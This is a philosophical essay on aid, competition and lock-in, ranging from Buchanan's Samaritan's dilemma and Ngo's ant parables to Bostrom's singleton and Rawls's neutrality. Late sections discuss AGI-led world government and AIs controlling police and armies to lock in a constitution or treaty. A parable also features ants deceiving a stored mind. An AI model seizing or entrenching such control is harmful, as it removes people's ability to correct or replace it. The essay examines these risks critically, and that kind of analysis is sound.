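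Buchanan was concerned with the helper as much as the person helped. Marciano (2021), in *Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay for ProMarket, explains that Buchanan's Samaritan gives to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no satisfaction from giving itself. Ants who simply enjoyed feeding grasshoppers would face no dilemma, but they would still be doing all the work, and Buchanan objected to that asymmetry. He thought people had become too soft to accept pain now for the sake of a better relationship later, and he called the quality they lacked strategic courage. As Sescon (2016) summarises his view, modern man can no longer make the choices needed to avoid exploitation by predators of his own species.

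Altruism seems to make this worse. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. It also finds that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that once the pattern is common, a few individuals who behave differently will not displace it.

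Buchanan's remedy depends on the recipient surviving the refusal. In Marciano's account, the recipient eventually makes an effort and the Samaritan can then help, but a grasshopper that starves will never get to make that effort. Other grasshoppers may learn from its death, but letting one creature die as a warning to others is much harder to justify than refusing someone a gift for their own good. If it is the last grasshopper, there are no others to learn. Preserving incentives is a good reason to refuse help when the loss is small and people can recover from it, but a weak reason to let a whole way of life disappear.

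### Checking claims and trusting the checkers

Buchanan also recommended institutions that keep helpers from becoming personally involved in welfare programmes, according to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025). An official applying a rule can probably refuse help more easily than an ant facing a hungry grasshopper.

Ngo's ants try something like this after they feed the flood victim. Hundreds of creatures hear about it and arrive with stories of accidental loss, some true and some false. The ants decide to feed only those who can prove they were not at fault. Fraud becomes more sophisticated, so the paperwork grows, and other creatures move their food into large storehouses that can handle the paperwork. Several storehouses then fail in the same year. The ants respond with regulations, inspectors and taxes, until they are so busy running the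 system that they produce no food of their own.

Anderson had noticed a related problem with luck egalitarianism. If compensation goes only to people whose misfortune is not their fault, everyone has a reason to blame bad luck. A student in the Pomona College class wondered whether her own theory, which concentrates on ending oppression, would also encourage people to present themselves as oppressed. That concern is reasonable because any condition on help rewards those who appear to meet it. But dropping the condition creates a problem too. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* relays the objection that treating negligent people case by case, as they turn up, invites them to free-ride.

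Dworkin's own answer to brute luck was hypothetical insurance. In Pomona College's account, we imagine what cover people would buy if they did not know whether they had some disabling condition. The state then collects the average premium through taxes and pays everyone who turns out to have the condition. If floods destroy a store worth 100 measures for one creature in twenty each year, and everyone would want full cover, each creature pays five measures a year plus the cost of running the scheme. The scheme can't rest on consent, because nobody bought the policy, and someone still has to check that each store claimed as lost existed and was flooded.

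In a version of the story by one of Ngo's readers, the ants grow 50% more food than everyone needs, so they give everyone the basics without checking who qualifies and let them work for luxuries. This avoids fraud and most of the bureaucracy, and nobody has to tell a humiliating story to eat. But it depends on the surplus, which won't last if the recipients can copy themselves as fast as Bostrom's uploads.

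Power corrupts some of Ngo's ants, and a few become petty tyrants. In the next refusal, the colony has learned from this and turns the grasshopper away to limit its own power. The danger is real, but the argument is suspiciously convenient, since Ngo adds that the ants keep all the food for themselves. Because they own all the grain, they already have the power of life and death over the grasshopper. Refusing to set up a relief authority leaves them with that power and no rules for using it.

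One ant then whispers to the grasshopper to meet it outside at dusk for food, so that they can "preserve the law and still forgive the deviation". Ngo once moved this line earlier, reasoning that a grasshopper that was merely unlucky has done nothing to forgive. A reader persuaded him to move it back, arguing that individuals can still be kind when a system has become too rigid to be. That may be true of any one winter, but a grasshopper's survival would depend on which ant it happened to meet, and Buchanan's problem would return if the secret got out.

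### Fear of the hungry

In another version, the rejected grasshopper finds others of its kind, and hunger turns them into locusts. The swarm crushes the ants and strips their stores. In the next version, the ants know about locusts. They say nothing and kill the grasshopper, losing a dozen of their own, then feed it to their queen.

Fear can therefore give the ants a reason to feed grasshoppers or to massacre them, depending on which does the ants less harm. If giving up a meal hurts them less than losing a dozen ants, frightened ants will feed the grasshopper, but only until they find a safer way to kill it. They will also have no reason to feed a creature too weak to threaten anyone, though it may need help most. The massacre is plainly worse than all the refusals before it. A duty to rescue can end when helping requires too great a sacrifice, but that doesn't give the ants a right to kill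 a creature for what others like it might do.

### Laughter and love

The story then moves to the far future. The grasshopper is the last remnant of humans who chose individual freedom, and the ants have spread across galaxies by caring only about expansion. Asked what it did with its summer, the grasshopper says the galaxies were empty then, and it spent its resources on "laughter and love" and gave little thought to the race. The ants, who have enormous stockpiles but do not know what they are for, reply that helping would go against their nature.

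Dworkin's theory seems at first to favour the ants. As *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) reports, he would allow inequalities that arise because some people "choose to invest rather than consume", so the ants, who invested, may have more. His test for equal resources is whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle to their own. The grasshopper would like the ants' grain, but presumably not the summer of work that produced it. On Pomona College's reading, the comparison also leaves out losses from option luck, meaning the results of gambles people chose to take.

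Someone can end up with less because of their choices without having been imprudent. Prudence means looking after one's own aims over time. Aesop's grasshopper is imprudent because it wants to eat in winter but forgets to prepare. The grasshopper of the far future wanted laughter and love, and got them. If it also wanted them to last forever, it misjudged the means, but if it wanted a long and good summer, it did nothing foolish, even if winter followed. One of Ngo's readers wrote that the human life he hoped to see flourish might need only a few hundred thousand years, not billions.

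It is harder to call the ants prudent. Suppose savings grow by 3% a year, with a 1% chance each year of losing them all. Waiting a year multiplies the expected amount by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02. If twice as much is always twice as good, it is always better to wait another year, so an ant that follows this rule never enjoys anything. The ants might answer that they will stop saving when no unclaimed galaxies are left within reach. That would be sensible if they had a purpose for the galaxies, but they admit they have none.

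Ngo's grasshopper says it is no longer as foolish as it once was, which counts against this defence. But it says so while starving and asking for help, when anyone might wish they had saved more. Its regret is some evidence that it misjudged how long the good times would last, but much weaker evidence that laughter and love were a waste.

Treating the grasshopper's loss as option luck raises another problem. Dworkin's gambler could have declined the risk, but the grasshopper could have avoided losing only by competing as the ants did, because agents that spend their resources fall behind those that use them to grow. Competing that way would have meant giving up most of what it wanted to protect, so it would not have been worthwhile as insurance. The ants may also have helped cause the scarcity. *A few more ants and grasshoppers*, a reply to Ngo, is set in an "ant-made winter", and its grasshopper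 had stored food. If the winners caused the winter, they owe the loser compensation, and its habits in summer hardly matter.

Anderson's objection applies less well here, because it concerns how citizens treat one another, and the ants and the grasshopper share no state. The duty to rescue extends beyond fellow citizens, but it depends on how much the rescuer must give up, which could be very little in this case. Ngo remarked in a discussion with readers that helping can take very few resources if it only means storing a mind until the expansion is over.

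### A promise to run the grasshopper again

In the last version, the grasshopper offers a trade instead of asking for charity. The ants take its energy reserves and record every computational shortcut in its mind, which makes their expansion very slightly faster. In return, they store the mind in compressed form. When the expansion reaches its physical limits and the ants can turn to whatever they were expanding for, they are to run the grasshopper again on a small part of a computer made of stars.

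A reader replied with a sequel in which, as soon as the ants have taken the grasshopper apart, one of them orders the rest of the grasshopper's mind deleted to save energy. Another protests that they made a fair trade, and the first asks whether the grasshopper is going to sue. The ants had lied to the grasshopper because seizing what it had by force would have used 30% more resources.

Ngo's two parties trade under timeless decision theory, which is meant to deal with this problem. Under the theory, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. If the grasshopper can predict that the ants will cheat, it will resist, and the ants will have to spend the extra 30%. Ants that can be relied on to keep promises avoid this, and they come out ahead as long as storing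 the grasshopper and running it later takes fewer resources than the fight would have.

This works only if the grasshopper can tell honest ants from dishonest ones. Ants that merely seem honest do best, because they avoid both the fight and having to keep the promise. The ants can read the grasshopper's mind line by line, but nothing in the story suggests that the grasshopper can read theirs. Two parties of comparable power might inspect each other, or hold something back until the other had kept its side of the deal, but a starving grasshopper has to hand over everything first. It is also doubtful that the grasshopper's consent makes the deal legitimate, since the alternative was death.

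A reliable commitment can also be frightening. In a second sequel by the same reader, the grasshopper wakes in endless pain. The ants had committed to torturing anyone who failed to join them by a certain date, and they keep their word even though the grasshopper had never heard of the deadline.

### Who decides which minds to wake

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives later generations a different reason to restore stored minds. He treats a mind's identity as a pattern of information that other beings can carry to some degree. A rational agent with pattern u then tries to maximise

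S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i, and c(i), its connectedness, measures how much of u it carries. A community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, shared memories and history. Hendrycks proposes a "continuation commons", a pool of archives and computing power with which future communities could restore people and AIs that no longer exist.

He expects the powerful to maintain the commons because they will not always be powerful. Today's most capable mind will one day be obsolete and will depend on its successors, so it has reason to support the practice of looking after predecessors. This might protect the grasshopper while the ants still expect someone to overtake them. It gives less protection at the end of the race, when the promise has to be kept, because a colony that has won for good and expects no successors has nothing to gain from the practice.

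In this scheme, whoever controls the computing power at the time decides which minds to restore. They judge by "continuation standing", which an agent loses by creating risks to civilisation, destroying archives or wantonly harming the community. Hendrycks says a rational future would restore minds in proportion to the evidence that their return will preserve and increase connected wellbeing. The judges could gather some of that evidence by waking minds in a controlled simulation and watching how they behave before deciding whether to give them more resources. He thinks people alive now should act as though such an audit were possible, and that they may already be in one.

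Hendrycks wants a varied society, and his preferred measure of connectedness favors minds that carry something rare. It divides the credit for each piece of information among everyone who holds it. Suppose only one member of a community has a skill that makes up 1% of the community's pattern. The skill gives that member a connectedness of 0.01. Once 999 others have copied it, each carrier gets 0.00001. So even if the ants had counted the grasshopper as one of their own, recording its shortcuts would have reduced its claim on them. Its songs would be rare, but they count only if they are part of the ants' pattern, and they probably aren't, because these ants have never cared for singing.

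Hendrycks sees two advantages in the sanction: any restorer can apply it alone, and declining to wake a destructive mind saves resources. But a restorer saves just as much by wrongly refusing to wake a harmless one. A mind with copies in many archives has some protection, because another restorer may judge it differently. The ants hold the only copy of the grasshopper, and they would also be deciding whether to honor their own debt.

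Hendrycks proposes something like an appeal. He says the community should keep open a visible way to regain standing, so that cornered agents do not conclude that they have nothing to lose. This responds to the same worry the ants had about locusts, and it mainly helps agents who are awake and able to do damage. His account of the commons provides no hearing and no judge independent of those who would have to give up the computing power. He also says that a stable order of this kind selects for agents who preserve the selection rule. Most of the minds awake at any time would therefore approve of the rule, but they are the minds that survived under it. A mind in storage cannot object to the standard, offer new evidence or find out whether anyone has considered its case.

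## A single world authority that steers evolution

A mind in storage depends on the goodwill of whoever has already won the competition. Bostrom looked for a way to change the competition earlier, so that the agents we value do not lose it. He concluded that only a singleton, a single world authority, could do this. Some steps in his argument are stronger than others.

Bostrom starts with the hope that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before anyone evolves who could ask about its prospects. Anyone who evolved on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success. So the record is no evidence that progress was likely, and as Moore had pointed out, even real progress may not continue. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think either that competition will lead somewhere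 terrible or that it won't, and he considers what we could do if it would.

### Two bad futures

In the first of Bostrom's bad futures, the uploads keep outsourcing their thinking until no whole minds are left, only modules and large assemblies of modules trading with one another. Human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Once anyone can copy a module and connect it to others at high speed, a human-like mind may not be the best for any job. But Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and that the most efficient package might be about as complex as a person.

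This future would be bad because nobody in it would be conscious, even though it could be very rich and contain structures more intricate than a brain. Bostrom compares the assemblies to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He does not object to machines as such, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as a biological one.

In the other bad future, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, dancing and friendship for their own sake because a taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If that taste stops helping, selection may favour agents who do dull, repetitive work without a break for tiny gains in output.

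Competition has probably already led people into a way of life they would not have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Nobody could have put the choice to everyone alive. The example supports Bostrom's view that a better way of life can lose. It is less useful for predicting the long-run results of competition, because farming later made possible a world in which many people are healthier and richer than any hunter-gatherer.

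### Why a market might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect the eudaemonic type. The argument for relying on the market is that people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them. Governments do not usually tax investment to make sure that people take enough holidays, and it is not obvious why they should.

Property may be insecure. Non-eudaemonic agents that became very powerful could rob eudaemonic agents in a coup, in a series of small raids, or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Either side could rob the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even perfect policing would not protect the unclaimed resources in Hanson's race between the stars.

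A eudaemonic population's values may drift unless its members live forever without changing their minds, pass their preferences on to nearly all their descendants, or gain a convert for every member they lose. If 1% of members gave up these values in each generation and nobody adopted them, about 37% would still hold them after a hundred generations and about 5% after three hundred.

Finally, the survival of the eudaemonic type is a public good. Everyone who wants the type to survive benefits whether or not they have paid, which is why the million people in Bostrom's earlier example let it disappear.

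Drift is the hardest of these reasons to defend. A government may prevent theft because it is a wrong, and people caught in a free-rider problem would welcome a way out. But if eudaemonic agents think carefully and decide that they prefer work to games, a policy that keeps their numbers up preserves a type that its own members have chosen to abandon. Bostrom's concern makes more sense when the change is a side effect of an enhancement that the agent would have refused had it foreseen the result.

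### Changing what pays

Bostrom sees two possible solutions if competition leads somewhere bad by default. Society could prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising or make eudaemonic agents fitter.

Bostrom thinks prevention would fail. Checking copies and screening embryos could stop unwanted mutations, but not the unforeseen changes that come with learning and enhancement. Those changes could also divert Hanson's colonists from their plans. Preventing them might require a static society that banned experimentation and enhancement, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He reserves prevention for particular cases, such as a law against building powerful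 AIs with goals hostile to human values.

Bostrom therefore prefers to change the fitness function, which is set by nature and institutions and determines which types of agent multiply fastest. A ban on outsourcing would be wasteful, since he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax would limit it to the jobs where it is most useful, and the government could spend the revenue on subsidies for eudaemonic minds. He worries only about agents that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic ones. Many other non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful, as other species are to us, so he does not want to tax every kind out of existence.

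To see how such a tax could work, suppose two groups each own half of all wealth. One spends more on living well, so its wealth grows by 2% a year while the other's grows by 3%. Without a tax, the slower group would have about 27% of the total after a century and 1% after 471 years. Now suppose the government takes 0.5% of the faster group's wealth every year and gives it to the slower group. The faster group's wealth then grows by 2.5% a year. Because the groups are equally rich, the payment adds 0.5% to the slower group's wealth, which also grows by 2.5%. Each group keeps half of the total for as long as the tax continues.

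The rate depends on how large a share the government wants to protect. If the slower group owns a fraction s of all wealth, the levy that holds its share steady is

s × (3% − 2%)

so 0.5% is enough to protect a half, and 0.1% is enough to protect a tenth. The calculation assumes that the levy discourages nobody from working and that the slower group does not spend still more because it can count on the subsidy. Buchanan would have questioned the second assumption in particular.

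The levy becomes hard to sustain when someone is outside its reach. Imagine an untaxed rival power that starts with 1% of all wealth and grows by 3% a year, while the two groups together grow by 2.5%. It draws level with them after t years, where

99 × 1.025^t = 1 × 1.03^t

This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.025), or about 940 years. If the levy protected only a tenth of the wealth, the taxed society would grow by 2.9% a year, and the rival would still catch up, but only after more than 4,700 years.

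Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution, because selection would otherwise continue between countries. A single country can favour eudaemonic agents at home, but unless that policy also happens to maximise its output, the country will shrink in importance, disappear or abandon the policy. It might abandon the policy at once if its leaders foresee this. Where uploads can double their numbers in days, the process could take far less time than the centuries in this example.

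Bostrom also considers how a general war over resources could lead to the same result. The two types would probably form mixed coalitions rather than fight on opposite sides. These coalitions would compete for allies, and minds that could inspect one another might be able to commit themselves permanently to a coalition. Some eudaemonic agents could negotiate good terms with the eventual winner and remain safe permanently. The winning alliance would be a singleton, so Bostrom thinks it better to create one without the war. Eudaemonic agents who survived such a war would be safe only because they had picked the winning side, and the losers would have had no say in the settlement.

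### Forms of singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation and the allocation of land. A democratic world republic, a dictator, or a superintelligent machine could have these powers. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

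A moral code could also be a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to pay the levy and to favor one another. A power that refuses to pay escapes the 0.5%, but if exclusion from trade reduces its growth by 0.6 percentage points, it grows by 2.4% and falls behind those who pay. It would then do better to adopt the code. This works only if enough agents already follow the code and can detect those who cheat. Bostrom also suggests that all advanced cultures might come to share fundamentally the same values, which would leave little to enforce.

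Distance is a problem for any of these forms, because a singleton would have to control colonies many light years away for millions of years. Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, one of which would require the same desire in its descendants. Safety checks would improve with technology, so the chance of defection would approach zero, but it would have to fall fast enough. If it started at 1% and halved in each generation, the total risk would stay below 2%, whereas at a constant 1%, at least one defection would be more likely than not within 69 generations.

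### Whether anything less would do

Assadi names two alternatives to a world government, one of which is strong coordination among many parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked overfishing their waters. They agreed to limit the number of licences, divided the area into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They monitored and enforced the agreement themselves. Without a world government, countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

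The other alternative is a strong advantage for defence. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. If a rival cannot attack successfully, it matters much less that the rival has caught up in wealth. In the levy example, the taxed society is still growing by 2.5% a year when the rival catches up.

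Assadi sets out how confident someone would need to be to dismiss the danger. Call a future unchosen if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. If one of the three safeguards is necessary to avoid this, then

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each of the three safeguards has a 30% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of an unchosen future is at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

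The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about what the word "singleton" covers. Coordination strong enough to stop every defector would look much like the stable alliance or moral code that he already counts as one. Defence is a real alternative to a singleton because it could let each society ignore its competitors without any common authority.

Others question whether eudaemonic agents would need protection. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that anyone who cares about the far future could follow the patient civilisation's strategy of expanding first and building later. Christiano expects selection to favour such patience, as it favoured the savers. Tomasik accepts that this might let altruism survive as a minority outlook, but doubts that caring about events a million years away gives much advantage over shrewd people with shorter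 horizons.

The argument seems better suited to someone who wants the universe to contain happy people, and can wait to create them, than to someone who values love and jokes in their own life and must give these up while they wait. If all eudaemonic agents gave these up, the world would look like Bostrom's future of endless work until the competition ended.

### Who certifies and who authorises

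Someone would have to decide who pays the levy and who receives it. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and mentions restricting the ownership rights of non-eudaemonic ones. He says little about who would classify the agents or what would give anyone the right to do so.

An official would have to determine which of the outsourcing assemblies are conscious. The official could inspect how an assembly works and still not know whether it feels anything, because people disagree about what consciousness requires. The subsidy would also give every assembly a reason to imitate consciousness, just as Ngo's ants gave every hungry creature a reason to tell a story about bad luck.

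The hard workers raise a different problem because they are conscious and could object to the tax. An official would have to judge whether their lives contain enough that is worthwhile. Scientific discovery is productive, but it is also on Bostrom's list of things people enjoy for their own sake, so an upload that loves proving theorems all day might fit either category. So might a monk who has given up sex, games and good food. Taxing a module that feels nothing wrongs nobody, but giving conscious workers weaker property rights because of how they like to live comes close to creating a caste. A tax on outsourcing is easier to defend than a tax on a type of agent because officials only have to identify an activity, though they would still have to decide which minds deserve the subsidy.

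Religious authorities have made decisions of this kind. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched in southern France against Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect. The crusade lasted from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A levy is far milder than a massacre, but the crusaders also believed they were protecting what was most valuable. Holding that belief therefore cannot by itself give an authority the right to choose between value systems.

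The free-rider problem provides a better argument for the levy, at least for some of those who pay. A person who wants eudaemonic agents to survive, but sees no point in contributing alone, has a reason of their own to accept a levy that everyone pays. On Raz's view, the levy could therefore have authority over that person, but not over a worker who has no such wish, unless the worker has a moral reason to help. Such workers would lose a great deal, because small differences in growth compound. After 500 years of the levy, the slower group would be more than eleven times richer than without it, and the faster group would have less than a tenth of what it would otherwise own.

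Consent would justify the levy to everyone who gave it. But a singleton cannot exempt those who refuse, because they would then compete untaxed against those who pay. Justifying the levy by fair procedure instead requires an electorate, and officials who register some agents as non-eudaemonic might well be tempted to take away their votes too.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress, considers what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. If AGI quickly leads to much more capable systems, the first project to build it might gain a large enough lead to disarm every other power. The project's governing board would then in effect be a world government, although nobody had chosen it for that role.

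Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments instead of by a company or a single state. Corporate boards are not meant for governing, and a company's owners are a small fraction of society. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so none could gain power by multiplying its citizens. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

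Forethought does not recommend giving every country a vote. It doubts that the United States would agree, and it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from a single ruler. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented by a factor of a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone increases it by a factor of only about ten.

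This may be a good argument about which values would have some influence, but it is a poor argument that the authority would have a right to rule. If the member countries had 800 million people, about nine tenths of humanity would have no vote in the authority that governed them. They might be better off than under any realistic alternative, but people can receive benefits without owing obedience to whoever provides them. Forethought does say that wide participation in the project is desirable, and it proposes making the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

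### How anyone could remove it

A temporary authority has to step down when its time is up, but a singleton can by definition defeat any challenge to its supremacy. Voters in a democratic world republic could replace the people in office at every election without replacing the order itself. If elections stopped, they could not move elsewhere, and no outside power could help them.

Bostrom himself lists the protections that a singleton would remove. When one state among many fails, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. In a singleton, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." He thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable forever. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argued that comparison with other countries is especially dangerous to totalitarian rulers. Their regimes last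 only if reliable successors replace them, but as long as freer countries exist, the rulers must either expose those successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall behind their rivals. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. In a later passage that Assadi quotes, he adds that a global regime could let science and the economy stagnate, and that stagnation might even make the regime safer, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

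New technology could solve the problem of succession more directly. Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. It would periodically run an original copy to check that the working versions had not changed. Human rulers might also live indefinitely. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could fill every government and military position with copies of himself.

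Rulers would not need all of this at the beginning. In what Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the last and has a 95% chance of success. Ten stages last 10,230 years, and the government has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. If every stage lasted only ten years, with the same odds, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. This is a serious problem for Forethought's own proposal of a temporary world authority. People or machines that the authority did not control would have to enforce the agreement to renegotiate, and they would have to be in place before it became dominant.

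Popular support would not show that the authority had remained legitimate. Rulers who can design new minds can make those minds like the regime, and Forethought thinks a future dictatorship is more likely to have a population like this than one that secretly hates its rulers. A gentler singleton would face a similar problem. If the levy enlarges the groups that benefit from it, later majorities will tend to approve of it, partly because the levy helped those groups grow.

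A government can also lock in an outcome without making change impossible. Forethought adopts a definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The definition covers rulers who could change course but almost certainly never will.

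### Decay and competence

Hanson objects to world government mainly because it might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that biospheres and industries with many firms tend to keep innovating, while individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to decline. Software becomes harder to change as its parts grow more dependent on one another, until someone replaces it. Hanson fears that a world government would decay in the same way, but with nothing to replace it. He grants that it could also prevent wars and deal with global problems, and he asks whether a very simple, modular government would avoid the decay.

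Some of these analogies fit better than others. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. Decay would also weaken the case against world government in one respect, because a decaying regime might collapse before it could impose its values forever. That collapse would also end Bostrom's levy. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

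In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about the opposite, a world government competent enough to last. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy works as well as he hopes, it could make a world government that competent. Hanson thinks that if people gave such a government the goals of preserving itself for as long as possible and pleasing its residents in the meantime, it might suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

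*Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that capable government reduces the need for competition, and with it the cultural evolution that removes harmful customs. Hanson expects that some places would use this power well and others badly, and that the better-adapted places would prevail in the long run. That process requires many places, so a singleton would end it. Ending competition is also how a singleton would protect eudaemonic agents from being outcompeted. Hanson and Bostrom largely agree on this effect, but Hanson relies on competition to correct mistakes, while Bostrom thinks it may destroy everything worth having.

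### Lighter forms

Bostrom replies that critics of world government have only one kind of singleton in mind, a rigid bureaucracy that tends to expand its own powers. A singleton might instead be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies, so that people could compare their way of life with others, and it could allow experiments because it could still step in later.

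How far this helps depends on what the singleton has to do. One that only prevented war and theft could intrude very little, but the slower group would still fall to 1% in 471 years. To run the levy, the singleton must measure everyone's wealth, classify minds and collect payments everywhere, which could require a great deal of surveillance even if the levy took little from anyone in a given year.

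Making a singleton democratic would meet the objection that nobody chose the rulers, at least if the electorate is the right one. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, objects that voters already know too little about national politics and would know even less about a world government. He thinks it would be worse still that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving away. Variety within the singleton would restore some of that choice, but only for as long as the singleton allowed it.

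A shared moral code seems the least oppressive form, because it has no rulers who could abuse their position. It might also be the hardest to correct. Nobody could vote it out, and if followers must shun anyone who breaks the code, few may listen to a person who proposes changing it.

Lock-in could happen even without a singleton. Forethought notes that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by handing their police and armies to AIs that enforce a treaty. A lasting advantage for defence could also preserve the division of resources that existed when the advantage began. So both of Assadi's alternatives could make an early mistake permanent, but they would at least leave several powers in existence, and people in one could see how those in another lived.

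*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that adapting existing liberal institutions is a better way to manage the far future than creating radically new ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that committing now to a particular vision of the best future would be a great mistake. He prefers a society in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. An authority with that aim would have less reason to classify lives as worthwhile or empty. MacAskill deliberately leaves aside whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.

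A right to leave would answer much of Somin's objection, but Bostrom's argument seems to rule it out, because a colony that seceded and stopped paying the levy would become the untaxed rival in the earlier example. That rival, however, started with 1% of all wealth and needed about 940 years to catch up. At those rates, a world authority could let small groups leave and still have centuries to negotiate with them, or to learn that they had been right to leave. It would not have that time if the colony were full of uploads that doubled in number every few days.

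## A liberal state and Quebec's language laws

Unlike a group that leaves a world authority, most people who fear for their way of life have nowhere to take it. They live among neighbours who want other things, under laws that apply to everyone. A liberal state gives all of them the same rights and does not judge which way of life is best. Some ways of life will still disappear, and liberals disagree about whether the state may act to prevent this.

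### Losses under just institutions

Rawls gave one well-known answer in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), and developed it in a lecture with the same title in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He agreed with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that there is no social world without loss. No society has room for everything worth living for, and institutions that suit some of these things work against others. A city whose shops and offices open every day, for example, cannot also offer the experience of a whole community at rest on the Sabbath. Rawls thought that worthy ways of life may lose out even under just institutions, and that we may have good reason to mourn them.

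In his view, a way of life can lose because it conflicts directly with justice, as slaveholding did in ancient Athens and the American South. It can also be permissible but fail to win enough followers once everyone is free to choose. His example of the second is a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals. That seems an odd choice, because such a religion already conflicts with justice. A clearer example would be a farming sect that persecutes nobody but whose children gradually leave for the city.

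Whether a state takes sides against the sect by letting it disappear depends on what we mean by neutrality. Neutrality of procedure requires a decision procedure that people could justify without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to impartiality and consistency. Rawls does not claim this for his theory, which starts from a moral idea of citizens as free and equal. Neutrality of aim means that the state does not set out to favour any way of life. Rawls claims this for his theory, at least for the constitution and basic questions of justice. Neutrality of effect means that the state's policies leave no way of life better or worse placed.

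Rawls gives up neutrality of effect because no state could achieve it. Suppose a country makes it legal to leave one's church. Churches that kept their members through fear will shrink, and churches that people enjoy attending probably won't. To cancel this effect, officials would have to support the shrinking churches until they regained their members. Members of every other church could then complain that the state was favouring their rivals.

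The effects are especially hard to avoid in schools. Rawls considers religious sects that want to live apart from the modern world. He would require their children to learn their rights, including the right to leave the religion, and to become able to support themselves and cooperate with other citizens. He would not have schools teach them to value independence for its own sake, though he thinks the liberalisms of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill might. But he admits that his more limited requirement may sometimes have the same result, since a girl who learns that she may leave might do so. He thinks we may have to accept such consequences, often with regret.

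Rawls also sets two requirements for a loss to show that a liberal society is unfairly biased. First, the outcome must be lopsided, for instance because only individualistic ways of life can last, or because they dominate so much that religious and communal associations cannot flourish. Second, the conditions that produced this outcome must be unjust. A society would meet both requirements if banks refused to lend to members of religious communities and such communities died out everywhere as a result. But if young people in these communities had fair access to land, credit and schooling and still preferred the city, the society would not be unfairly biased.

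Under Rawls's test, whether a society is unfairly biased depends almost entirely on whether its conditions are unjust. If every communal way of life vanished although everyone had followed his principles throughout, the society would not count as unfairly biased. This will not reassure a critic who thinks the principles themselves are hostile to communities. Rawls sees the difficulty and answers that only a theory of justice can determine how much room different ways of life should have, so the critic needs to propose a better one. This is a fair challenge, but it means that the test cannot settle a dispute about the principles behind it.

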